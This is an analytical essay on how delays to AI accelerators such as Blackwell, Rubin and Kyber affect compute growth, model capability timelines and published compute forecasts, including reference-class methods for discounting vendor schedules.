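The effect of Blackwell's delay on training has not been measured. The public dates are consistent with no delay to OpenAI's models, but also with a delay of three or four months, about as long as Blackwell customers waited for racks in volume. The absence of complaints isn't strong evidence that there was no delay, because a developer has little reason to tell investors and competitors that it is behind, and may not know what would have happened with earlier chips.

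Some effects of chip delays may never show up as a late model. A developer that expects fewer chips can plan a smaller model and release it on time, or take computing power from other work. According to *GPT 6*, in the spring of 2026 OpenAI was concentrating its compute on its next generation of models, apparently at the expense of its video product, Sora.

Developers short of chips can also cut research to protect the final training run. Cunningham estimates that this run may use a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, with much of the rest going to trials of designs and data. Suppose the final run takes 20 percent of a developer's computing budget and late chips reduce that budget by 10 percent. The developer can keep the run at full size by cutting everything else by 12.5 percent. The model then comes out on schedule, though perhaps slightly worse than it would have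 been.

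## Models that convert a compute shortfall into a delay in capability

Arithmetic can set rough limits on how long a late chip delays a model, though training histories can't show the actual delay. A developer whose compute stock grows 2.3-fold a year and whose next chip arrives three months late would end the year 9 to 19 percent short of its planned stock, or 1.4 to 3 months behind. That gap would soon be small compared with later purchases. A lasting fall in the growth rate would set the developer back far more, because it would fall further behind every year. In both cases, the delay in capability depends on whether better algorithms need more compute, which researchers still dispute.

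### One late product

Suppose the developer starts the year with a compute stock of 1 and plans to add 1.3, ending with 2.3. It spends its budget evenly through the year and plans to switch in July to a new chip with twice the computing power per dollar, so half of the year's budget will go to the new chip. These numbers are invented, though the growth rate is close to the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI gave for OpenAI's stock in 2025.

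Call the computing power that the whole budget would buy in old chips one unit. The plan then buys:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 units

These 1.5 units are the 1.3 that the developer needs to add. If the chip slips from July to October, it takes only a quarter of the budget. If older chips absorb the rest of the money, the developer gets:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 units

That is five sixths of the plan. The developer adds 1.08 instead of 1.3 and ends the year with 2.08, which is 9 percent less than 2.3. To convert the shortfall into time, divide it by the growth rate, using logarithms because growth compounds:

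delay = 12 months × ln(2.3 ÷ 2.08) ÷ ln(2.3) = 1.4 months

If the developer can't find other chips and leaves the money unspent, it buys nothing from July to September. Its purchases for the year come to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 unit, or two thirds of the plan. It ends the year with 1.87, which is 19 percent short and three months behind, since it had planned to reach that level at the end of September.

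Most real cases should fall between these two. Customers bought other chips while Blackwell was late, but much of that supply was already on its way. If half of the money goes to older chips, the shortfall is 14 percent and the delay is 2.2 months.

| Assumption changed | Older chips absorb the money | Nothing replaces the lost purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9%, 1.4 months | 19%, 3.0 months |
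| New chip 1.25 times as good | 3%, 0.5 months | 16%, 2.5 months |
| New chip 3.5 times as good | 16%, 2.5 months | 22%, 3.6 months |
| Chip six months late | 19%, 3.0 months | 38%, 6.8 months |
| Stock growing 1.5-fold a year | 6%, 1.7 months | 11%, 3.5 months |
| Stock growing fourfold a year | 12.5%, 1.2 months | 25%, 2.5 months |

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much better the new chip is than the old one, and performance per dollar isn't always the right comparison. Blackwell was only about 1.25 times as good as Hopper per packaging wafer, while Rubin is about 3.5 times as good as the B300 per gigabyte of memory. The same three-month slip could therefore delay capability by half a month in one year and two and a half months in another, even if customers replaced as many of the missing chips as they could.

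Faster growth makes the shortfall larger but the delay shorter, since a fast-growing developer makes up lost ground sooner.

The gap also shrinks if later chips arrive as planned. In the case where the developer buys older chips with the money, it would end the second year with 5.07 instead of 5.29, which is 4 percent short and 0.6 months behind. If every later chip is also three months late, the shortfall rises toward a limit of 17 percent, or 2.6 months.

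#### From compute to capability

A developer that is 1.4 months behind in compute may be less than 1.4 months behind in capability, because algorithms are improving too. Epoch AI estimates that they improve threefold a year, which would turn the 2.3-fold annual growth in compute here into 6.9-fold growth in effective compute. If algorithms keep improving at that pace regardless of chip delays, a 9 percent compute shortfall delays capability by 0.6 months and a 19 percent shortfall by 1.3 months. If algorithms slow down in step with compute, the delays are closer to 1.4 and 3 months.

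Suppose that time horizons double every seven months and that the developer had expected a four-hour horizon by a certain date. A delay of 0.6 months would leave it with a horizon of about 3.8 hours on that date, a delay of 1.4 months with about 3.5 hours, and a delay of three months with about 3 hours. Measurements of time horizons are so rough that an outsider would struggle to notice the smaller differences.

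### A lasting fall in growth

When compute growth slows for good, the delay builds up:

delay = years elapsed × (1 − new growth rate ÷ old growth rate)

The growth rates are again measured on a log scale, so half of 2.3-fold growth is about 1.5-fold. At half the old rate, a developer is one year behind the old trend after two years and two years behind after four.

Chip delays cause this kind of slowdown only if the gap between generations stays longer. If Nvidia released each generation after 15 months instead of 12, the computing power that a dollar buys would grow about 1.27-fold a year, down from Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.35-fold. If spending followed its expected path, our 2.3-fold annual growth would fall to 2.17-fold, and the developer would fall another 0.9 months behind each year. This delay would build slowly, but it would keep growing, unlike the delay from a single late chip.

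*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) extends the calculation from compute to capability. It starts from two trends. According to METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

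Their model has two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gains. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates, so:

horizon growth = *e* × (training compute growth + algorithm growth)

Here *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

The second part explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of research and assume that the only input is computing power for experiments:

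algorithm growth ∝ (experimental compute)^*λ* ÷ (algorithm level)^*β*

*λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithm growth settles down too. When algorithms lag behind, the top of the fraction outgrows the bottom and progress speeds up; when they get ahead, ideas run short and progress slows. The two sides balance when:

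algorithm growth = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × experimental compute growth

If a developer divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting into the first equation gives:

horizon growth = *e* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × compute growth

Horizon growth and compute growth were both constant from 2019 to 2025, so *e* must also have been constant. If *e* stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth. With Whitfill and colleagues' values of 0.454 for *e* and 0.95 for *λ* ÷ *β*, ten times as much compute eventually gives a horizon nearly eight times as long.

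### The test and the projection

To check that *e* is constant, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two openly available model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, across about four orders of magnitude. A constant *e* should produce straight lines with the same slope.

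A single slope roughly fit every combination of model family and benchmark. After each combination was allowed its own starting level, the slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which isn't the best use of the extra compute. Correcting for that raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

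Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive. They had only two model families, inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. A larger limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it covers only the first part of the forecasting model. It can't show whether better algorithms require more compute, which the forecast depends on.

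The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. Agents reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. At 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years, because agents reach this harder milestone later and more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown.

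The delay gets longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening lines might suggest. In a version that assumes this, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The delay gets slightly shorter if people as well as chips produce better algorithms. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

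The forecast changes much more if algorithmic progress doesn't require extra compute. With the same value of 0.95, training compute directly accounts for only about half of the growth in effective compute. Halving the growth of training compute would slow the horizon's growth by 26 percent, and four years of this slower growth would put capability one year behind instead of two.

### Longer waits for larger clusters

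In 2025, Epoch AI gave a reason to expect slower growth even if OpenAI's projections are wrong. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because the projects are larger.

A developer spending less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment usually needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, building a very large site or its power plant takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. On average, the wait grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute.

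On the old trend, a developer with OpenAI's $15 billion of compute in 2025 would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moves that date to about 2035. The 67-fold increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion lengthens investors' wait by only about 1.8 years. The rest of the five-year delay must build up over successive rounds of investment, because investors wait longer in each one.

Late chips could add to this. If a round takes two years and a late chip holds up each one by three months, growth slows by about 11 percent. But if the building is ready last, the late chip adds no delay.

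Lead times may also grow more slowly than this. Epoch AI thinks an increase of only four months for each tenfold rise is plausible, and cites how quickly xAI built Colossus. It also expects training runs to keep growing quickly for a year or two after total compute slows, as developers give them a larger share of it.

The leading developers' spending shows little sign of the slowdown. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. A forecaster therefore shouldn't yet assume that a slowdown has begun. The argument could still be right, because a company can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking over capacity that others have already started to build.

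### Do better algorithms need more compute?

If researchers can find better algorithms with a few GPUs, a shortage of new accelerators will barely slow them down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, drawn from the models' technical reports. For each, it estimates how much compute the original experiments used and what hardware they ran on.

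Many of the 36 improvements had needed very little computation. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight GPUs. They used about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the large training run worked out earlier for 20,000 H100s. Nine improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a full model. Barnett concluded that about half of the improvements would still have been possible if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more computation than it took to train GPT-2.

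For improvements that did need substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Ideas may be getting harder to find, or researchers may just be using whatever hardware they have. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical improvement would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. A leading developer could still find that many chips during a shortage.

These figures understate how much compute research needs, though. Barnett counted published successes, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the work of checking that a method still helps at full scale. The count also excludes the leading companies' secret methods and all post-training work. A developer with 10 percent fewer chips can still run any single experiment on Barnett's list, but it may have to run 10 percent fewer experiments overall.

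#### Research with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development, to estimate the effect of a developer suddenly losing 90 percent of its research and training compute. In the simulation, progress became about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

The developer keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability doesn't drop. What falls is the amount of new training and experimentation it can do each month. Progress slows by less than a factor of ten because the developer takes longer to reach each level of capability and has better algorithms by the time it gets there. In a simplified version, with *a* as the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1 percent of extra compute and *β* again as the rate at which ideas get harder to find, the slowdown is:

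slowdown = 10^((*a* + *β*) ÷ (1 + *β*))

If ideas don't get harder to find, *β* is zero and the slowdown is only the fall in research effort, a factor of 10^*a*. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. The estimate of *a* came from polling AI researchers, who presumably had no experience of working with 90 percent fewer chips.

If a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, the implied exponent is about 0.78. If the same exponent held for small cuts, a developer with 9 percent less compute would progress about 7 percent more slowly. Over six months it would lose about two weeks, slightly less than the 0.6 months in the calculation where algorithms improve regardless of chips. The loss is small because the shortage is temporary and the developer keeps working through it.

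Policy proposals involve much larger cuts in compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of developers' compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up) by about a year. In their example of a developer today, that work uses 64 percent. If a permanent cut of roughly three quarters causes a delay of only about a year, a three-month slip in one product should matter far less.

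#### Kaplan's account of Claude

The best evidence so far from inside a leading developer comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records.

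That figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the announcement. But it covers only "most" models, and one reply notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

A late chip would rarely stop a run of 10^26 operations, which is modest by current standards. At 40 percent utilization, finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, an eighth of the number Epoch AI estimates the Denton site could hold in July 2026. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $210 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its latest rate.

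A compute shortfall might still slow the research that made the run so efficient. If better algorithms account for most of the gains, the size of the slowdown depends mostly on whether improving those algorithms takes compute. Suppose algorithms account for 80 percent of the growth in effective compute, and compute growth halves. Progress slows by 10 percent if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but by half if they depend on compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume. Kaplan's account doesn't show which case applies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that compute remained an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

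Kaplan's figures also suggest that a developer waiting for chips can keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reports, and the gains came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but a developer can do it without building a larger cluster for pretraining. The scores are only roughly comparable, since Anthropic tested the models under different settings.

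OpenAI's data could support a larger role for hardware. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their fitted trend steepens in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model trained entirely on Blackwell racks. Larger Blackwell clusters might explain some of the acceleration, but so might better algorithms, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Growth in capability scores accelerated much less.

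### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was merging. Chips may matter more than before if AI can replace human researchers but not experiments, and less if it can find better algorithms without many experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much AI speeds up AI R&D. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) summarizes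 the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The estimate is uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A shortage of chips for experiments would be an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck.

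Training compute is only part of what a developer uses, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, so that their extra ideas don't go untested. Allowing for those purchases lowers AI's own share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

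software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles labor, progress is only 1.46 times as fast with the same compute, but twice as fast if compute doubles too. Some evidence from outside the model also suggests that overall progress speeds up less than the work does. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The AI tools have improved since. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the amount of code Anthropic was merging that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output by the second quarter, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

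In Tadepalli's model, a 9 percent shortage of research compute slows software progress by about 4 percent if labor stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for human researchers, because a chip shortage doesn't reduce their labor. But if AI did all the labor and ran on the same scarce chips, the shortage would cut both inputs and slow progress by the full 9 percent. Automation could therefore roughly double the effect of a chip delay, unless the developer protected research by taking chips away from paying customers.

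Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve efficiency much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer whose old chips limited it to the smaller run would gain little from finding the method.

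Davidson expects this to matter less than it seems, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and training runs don't grow much in between. In another invented example, a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations performs as well as the previous year's algorithms would have with 10^26, a gain of about 3.3 times. At the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms would have shown a gain of 2.5 times, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on extra compute.

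If such gains are large enough, progress could stop depending on more chips. Each improvement would make AI researchers more productive, so they would find the next one sooner, even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their result holds only as long as it doesn't. McCandlish thinks AI's growing role in algorithm research may speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger.

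Each month of delay would also leave a developer further short of its planned capability if progress were faster. With time horizons doubling every seven months, a developer that is 1.4 months behind has a horizon about 13 percent shorter than planned. If horizons doubled every three and a half months, the same delay would leave it 24 percent shorter.

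## How forecasts should discount vendor schedules

Forecasters should subtract something for ordinary chip delays if they add up announced products, but not if they extend a trend in delivered compute, which already includes those delays. The best-known public forecasts hardly use launch dates, and chip makers have so far delivered slightly more computing power than the most detailed of those forecasts predicted.

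### What published forecasts assume

The most detailed forecast is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research within three years. *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean gets that rate by multiplying two yearly increases, about 1.35-fold in computing power per unit of chip area and about 1.65-fold in the chip area the industry makes.

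The 1.35 figure is Epoch AI's historical trend. Dean checked it against Nvidia's GB200 and the rumors about Rubin, but a three-month delay to Rubin wouldn't have changed it.

The 1.65 figure is based on suppliers' plans. TSMC had announced 1.6-fold yearly growth in packaging capacity, and SK hynix projected a similar rise in demand for its memory. Dean expected both to do better and assumed a doubling, then divided by 1.2 a year because new chips are harder to make, for reasons including lower yields and the need to convert production lines. Over three years, that division lowers projected annual chip production by 42 percent. The forecast therefore already contains a large discount for manufacturing trouble, but the discount does little more than offset Dean's optimism about the suppliers.

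The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates of deliveries, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Produced in 2024 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Produced in 2025 | 11 | 13.7 |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 sold, 12–16 running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | about 41 sold by September |

Chip makers delivered 25 percent more computing power in 2025 than Dean expected, even though Blackwell racks were late that spring. Dean overestimated the initial stock of computing power and underestimated its growth, so the two errors partly canceled.

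Whether the world was ahead of the forecast at the end of 2025 depends on whether chips count as available when they are sold or when they are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then. Only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and only 12 million if it takes two, so the choice of milestone matters more than the forecast's error.

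The last row is an inference. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. If that growth applies to the whole stock, the 16 million sold by September 2025 grew to about 41 million a year later, which fits the growth in quarterly deliveries. Liang's figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply about 44 million in July. That is probably too high, perhaps because it draws on the planned capacity of sites still under construction.

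Dean's figures for the leading developer have held up too. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million.

#### Later forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since built the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats compute as an input whose growth may slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment or energy. The model uses growth rates instead of a list of products. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the model's projected compute growth slows over time.

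The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had updated the input data since December 2025, and that one of the three forecasters had become more optimistic about data center spending since then. The model therefore didn't include any 2026 news about Rubin. The new version does simulate the leading developer's training runs, so better algorithms take effect only after a new model has been trained on them. A late cluster could change the results of that simulation if someone added the delay to the inputs.

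The update also estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. Since deliveries kept up with the scenario's compute forecast, late chips probably don't explain the slower pace.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI, extends the AI Futures Project's work to estimate the world's computing total. That total rises from 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Yearly growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold over the period, mainly because of a limited supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecasters expect about 700 machines by 2031. If half of their capacity goes to AI chips, they could support 390 to 430 GW of new computing, only slightly more than the forecast requires.

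An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the AI Futures Project's newest estimate for 2030 as 300 GW, down from the 435 GW it estimated in 2025. Limits on factories and their equipment can evidently change a forecast much more than one late product does.

The forecast of Europe's share needs a discount because it relies on a database of announced data centers and assumes that companies mostly build what they have announced. It has European capacity rising from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. If companies completed only half of the additional 19 GW and nobody built anything else, Europe's share in 2031 would be about 3 percent instead of nearly 6. But Europe 2031 points out that the database also misses projects that nobody has announced yet. SynMax found that these two errors nearly canceled in its US list over nine months, but they may not cancel over five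 years.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an older Epoch AI study by Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues (2024), used wide ranges instead of launch dates. It assumed that the output of packaging and high-bandwidth memory would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, and concluded that a developer could probably get enough chips by 2030 for a training run on 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 to 400 million. The central figure of 100 million no longer looks optimistic. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 only doubled every year, the total would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and such a run would need about a sixth of them.

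### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose that chips always arrive *d* months after their makers promise them. What customers receive today is what the roadmap promised for *d* months ago:

delivered(*t*) = promised(*t* − *d*)

If the promised amounts grow at a steady rate and the delay is constant, the delivered amounts grow at the same rate from a lower level. At 2.25-fold growth a year, a three-month delay keeps deliveries 18 percent below the roadmap. A trend line through past deliveries already reflects both the growth rate and the shortfall, so a forecaster can extend it without discounting for the delay again.

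Subtracting another three months puts the forecast six months behind the roadmap. If a trend reaches 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the second discount removes 18 million of them, as many as Dean expected the whole world to have at the end of 2025.

Real delays vary, and a trend contains roughly their average. Only the difference counts as news:

adjustment = new delay − average past delay

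Nvidia's six dated launches were late by an average of 0.7 months. A forecast that extends Nvidia's past deliveries already includes that average delay, so if the next chip will be three months late, the forecast should move its deliveries back by only 2.3 months. If the chip is on time, the forecast should go up very slightly. Epoch AI fitted such a trend to Nvidia's chips and found that their total computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That period includes the A100 launch and the delayed H100 launch.

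Forecasts based on spending work the same way. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to keep raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, while each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power, so the computing power they buy would grow 2.2-fold a year. The 30 percent is a historical average, so it already reflects years in which buyers had to wait for a better chip.

The choice of growth rate matters more than the discount for a three-month slip, and it deserves more care. Two years of growth from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives about 101 million at 2.25-fold a year, 135 million at the latest rate of 2.6-fold, and 218 million at the 3.3-fold rate that Epoch AI fitted to the years from 2022.

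A forecast built from announced products doesn't use data on past deliveries, so it should be discounted for delays once. The same rule applies to each part of a mixed forecast. For example, Dean's division by 1.2 already allows for poor yields, so starting from those figures and then lowering Rubin's output for poor yields counts them twice.

### Reference classes

*Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) explains how to set such a discount. It describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. Planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect the record of others.

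Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy starts from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases whose outcomes are known. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate for the new case and then moves it toward the class average:

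corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

*r* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well intuitions about delays have predicted past outcomes. Among the accelerators in the launch record, those that shipped were an average of 1.4 months late. If an analyst feels that a new chip will be six months late, and *r* is 0.5 for the analyst's intuitions, the analyst should forecast a delay of 3.7 months, halfway between that average and the analyst's estimate.

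Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for public works and described its first practical use, a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about £64 million for unforeseen costs, bringing the total to roughly £320 million. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 57 percent to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget. The reviewers added this percentage to the £255 million and got £400 million. Adding it to the £320 million would have given £502 million and counted unforeseen costs twice.

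Chip makers met 70 percent of their public dates, so those dates are much more reliable than the students' predictions. Discounting their schedules by a percentage taken from rail projects would therefore be too harsh.

### From a promised date to a range of outcomes

A forecaster first has to decide which milestone the forecast depends on, then use the track record for that milestone. First shipment is the easiest to check, but a forecast of training runs depends on when clusters are installed, and the lag between the two varies. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

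The next choice is the reference class. A narrow class resembles the new chip more closely but has fewer cases, and a small class can easily show no failures at all. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

chance of a late chip = (late chips + 1) ÷ (all chips + 2)

| Reference class | Late or canceled | Raw rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
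| All dated promises | 6 of 20 | 30% | 32% |
| New designs only | 6 of 17 | 35% | 37% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Google | 3 of 14 | 21% | 25% |
| Nvidia and AMD, more than a year ahead | 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% |

The correction barely changes the estimates for the large classes, and it keeps the smallest class from implying that Nvidia and AMD are never late with a long-range promise. The estimates still range from 17 to 37 percent, which fairly reflects how little can be concluded from the record. Someone who wants a single number for an established vendor could reasonably use 25 percent.

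A forecast needs separate distributions for a chip's date, volume and specification. Makers don't publish their volume plans, so changes in analysts' forecasts, such as TrendForce's cut for Rubin, are probably the best substitute. The forecaster should measure volume from the first shipment onward. Otherwise a fault like Blackwell's low yield, which delayed the chip and also reduced its output, lowers the forecast twice.

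Combining several vendors makes the average result more reliable only if their delays are independent, and they aren't, because the big chip designers share suppliers of packaging and memory. Suppose five vendors each have a 30 percent chance of being late. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least four are late is 3 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a problem at a common supplier delays everyone, and that each vendor's own problems account for the rest of its 30 percent. The average number of late chips stays the same, but the chance that at least four are late rises to 11 percent. Shared suppliers are therefore a reason to widen the forecast's range but not to change its central estimate.

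To estimate when a site will start, the forecaster has to combine the date distributions for chips, racks, buildings and power by taking the latest of the four dates in each possible outcome. Adding the average delays overstates the wait because delays overlap.

Forecasters should update their probabilities as new evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on how much more often that evidence precedes an on-time launch than a late one. Rubin first taped out in June 2025, about 14 months before the earliest reported volume shipments, and customers received samples about six months before those shipments. Suppose a chip has a 75 percent chance of being on time, and customers have samples six months before the deadline in 90 percent of on-time cases and 30 percent of late ones. The chance of an on-time launch then rises to 90 percent if customers have samples by that point and falls to 30 percent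 if they don't.

A tape-out is weaker evidence because the design may need another one. Memory qualification is better evidence of volume and speed, as it was for Rubin's HBM4. Revenue comes last, but it is the only one of these signs that measures what customers received.

### Rubin Ultra and Kyber

Nvidia promised Rubin Ultra and its Kyber rack for 2027, but has reportedly halved the number of dies in the GPU and postponed the rack to 2028. Suppose a forecaster took the original roadmap at face value and now wants to correct their forecast. The probabilities below are judgments, informed by the record where it helps. All delays are measured from the end of 2027.

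The record of established vendors suggests a 25 percent chance that the GPU will be late. Their late chips slipped by one to four months, but newcomers' nine-month delays suggest a small chance of a much longer one. A reasonable distribution is 75 percent on time, 20 percent three months late and 5 percent nine months late, for an average delay of about one month. The smaller package should make the GPU easier to build than the original, but uncertainty about its memory makes a delay more likely, so 75 percent remains a reasonable estimate.

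A forecast for Kyber should adjust the base rate for specific evidence. A new design has a 37 percent chance of being late, or odds of 0.59 to 1. If a detailed report of a manufacturing problem is four times as likely to appear when a product is late as when it is on time, the odds rise to 2.3 to 1, or 70 percent. That ratio is on the high side, since two of the five earlier reports about Nvidia with known outcomes were wrong. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact" but gave no date for the rack, a response that might be one and a half times as likely if the rack is late. Including that response raises the chance to 78 percent, or about 80.

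If Kyber is late, SemiAnalysis's "more than a year" is the natural central estimate of the delay. One way to split the 80 percent chance of a delay is 20 percent for six months, 40 percent for a year, and 20 percent for two years, with the two-year case also covering cancellation. Kyber's average delay is then 10.8 months, including the 20 percent chance of no delay.

Suppose the building has a 72 percent chance of being on time, as in Goldman Sachs' figures, a 20 percent chance of being six months late and an 8 percent chance of being a year late. A customer whose site can use only Kyber has to wait for the GPU, the rack and the building. If their delays are independent, all three are on time in 11 percent of cases, and the site starts 11.5 months late on average. Adding the three average delays would give 14 months.

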